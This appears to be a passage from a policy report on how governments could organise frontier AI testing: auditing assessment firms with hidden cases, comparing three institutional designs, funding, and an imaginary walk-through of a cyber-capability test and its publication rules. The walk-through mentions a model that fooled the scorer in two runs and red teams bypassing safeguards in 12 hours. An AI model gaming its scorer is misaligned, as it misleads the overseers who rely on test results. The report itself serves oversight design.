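A public institute could check assessment firms by giving them models whose abilities it already knows. Suppose it wants firms to detect at least 80% of dangerous abilities, and it gives each firm 20 hidden cases. If the pass mark is 14, a firm that detects 80% will pass about 91% of the time, while a firm that detects only half will pass about 6% of the time. The institute would need new cases for each round, since firms would remember the old ones.

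The main danger is that developers will pick the most lenient assessor, as the six companies in the American accord could. A government could prevent this by charging every developer a fee and assigning assessors at random.

| | One institute with separate teams | Research institute and separate decision-maker | Accredited assessors with public checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, since one organisation handles the model | Slower, unless the decision-maker sets thresholds in advance | Slow to set up, then able to test many models at once |
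| Independence | Depends on reviewers who can disagree in public | Good, if the decision-maker does not control the research budget | Poor if developers choose the assessors, better with random assignment |
| Cost | One set of experts and computers | Some duplication, because both bodies need experts | Developers can pay for tests, but the state still pays for checks |
| Expertise | Keeps scarce people together | Divides them | Divides them at first, but may train more |
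| Openness | Depends on a publication rule | Outsiders can compare the advice with the decision | Firms may keep methods secret, but the state can publish how well they perform |

None of these designs is cheap. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. UK AISI has reported funding of £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the new money were spread over three years, the institute would have about £106 million a year, roughly what the Ada Lovelace Institute thought a whole regulatory system would need.

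For frontier models, one institute with separate teams seems the best choice while experts are scarce and developers decide on releases. A separate decision-maker makes more sense once a government can block a release, because the testers will then be under more pressure. Accredited assessors are better suited to the many ordinary products that no institute has time to test. A government could start with one institute and add assessors later, when enough people have been trained.

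### One release under the first design: an illustration

The developer, the institute and the numbers in this example are imaginary. The institute has 100 technical staff, of whom 60 do research, 30 test models and 10 review the tests. As in Britain today, developers give it access voluntarily and decide on their own releases.

In January, a panel of outside scientists, government security experts and the head of review sets the thresholds for the year. Developers and the testing team can comment but cannot vote. The panel decides that a model has a dangerous cyber ability if it takes over a specified simulated company network in more than 10% of runs, with its safeguards off and 50 million tokens per run. If a model has the ability, its safeguards should withstand 40 hours of an expert trying to bypass them. The research team tells the panel that this method detected the ability in 16 of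 20 older models known to have it, so it will miss some.

A developer that plans to launch a model on 1 June delivers it on 27 April. It names the exact version and agrees on which later changes would require a new test. Rost describes a similar arrangement at the FDA, which lets makers of AI medical devices specify acceptable changes in advance.

The testing team runs the network test 40 times, and the model succeeds in 11. Meanwhile, the red team gets past the safeguards in 12 hours. The testers write up the results but cannot send them to the developer as final findings until two reviewers have signed them.

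The reviewers had no part in designing or running the test. They read the records of all 11 successes and found that in two of them the model fooled the scorer instead of taking over the network. That leaves nine real successes in 40 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 38%. The model has crossed the threshold whether or not those two runs count. If the reviewers had found five such runs, the interval would have included 10%, and they would have asked for more tests.

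The developer gets the report on 22 May. It strengthens its filters and asks for another test, in which a different expert fails to get past them in 40 hours. The developer then decides to launch on 8 June, a week late, and to limit the advanced cyber functions to customers it has vetted. Ministers decide separately to warn the owners of small networks, and the institute approves neither decision.

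The developer can ask the institute to withhold details that would help an attacker, but not to change a finding. If it had launched on 1 June without waiting, the institute would have published the first result that day. The head of review applies these rules:

| When | What the institute publishes |
|---|---|
| January | The thresholds, the reasons for them and the method's known error rate |
| Launch day | The version tested, the dates when the model arrived and the findings went out, the number of runs, the result and any disagreement among reviewers |
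| A month after launch | The settings, token budget, elicitation effort, scoring rules and confidence intervals |
| After the developer fixes a weakness | How the red team got past the safeguards, if this no longer helps attackers |
| Every year | Pooled results, the models the institute did not test and every refusal of access |

For this release, the testing team borrows four researchers for two weeks. The institute limits such loans to six of its 60 researchers at once and makes up the time within six months by having testers help with research. The director can approve exceptions to the limit only in writing, and the board receives a list of them every quarter.

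If five models arrive in May, the institute will probably have to choose which to test. It tests those with the largest expected jump in ability and publishes the names of the untested models on the day they launch. Ministers may dislike admitting that a new model went untested. But if researchers had to help with every launch, the institute would fall behind on the next year's tests.
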